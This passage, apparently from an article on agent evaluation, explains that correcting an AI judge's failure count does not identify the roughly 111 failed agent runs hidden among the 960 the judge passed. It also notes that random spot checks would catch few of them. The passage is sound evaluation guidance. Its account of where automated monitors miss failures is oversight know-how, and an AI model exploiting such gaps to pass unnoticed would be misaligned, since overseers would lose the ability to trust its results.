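A good correction can help an operator decide whether to release an agent, but it doesn't change the verdict on any run. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 40 of 1,000 runs, and the corrected total was 143 failures. About 111 of those failures are among the 960 runs the judge passed, and the formula can't identify them. A customer whose refund never arrived is still owed the money, and a developer who trains the next agent on the passed runs will include all 111 failures. Checking 100 of the passed runs at random would find only about 12 of these failures.
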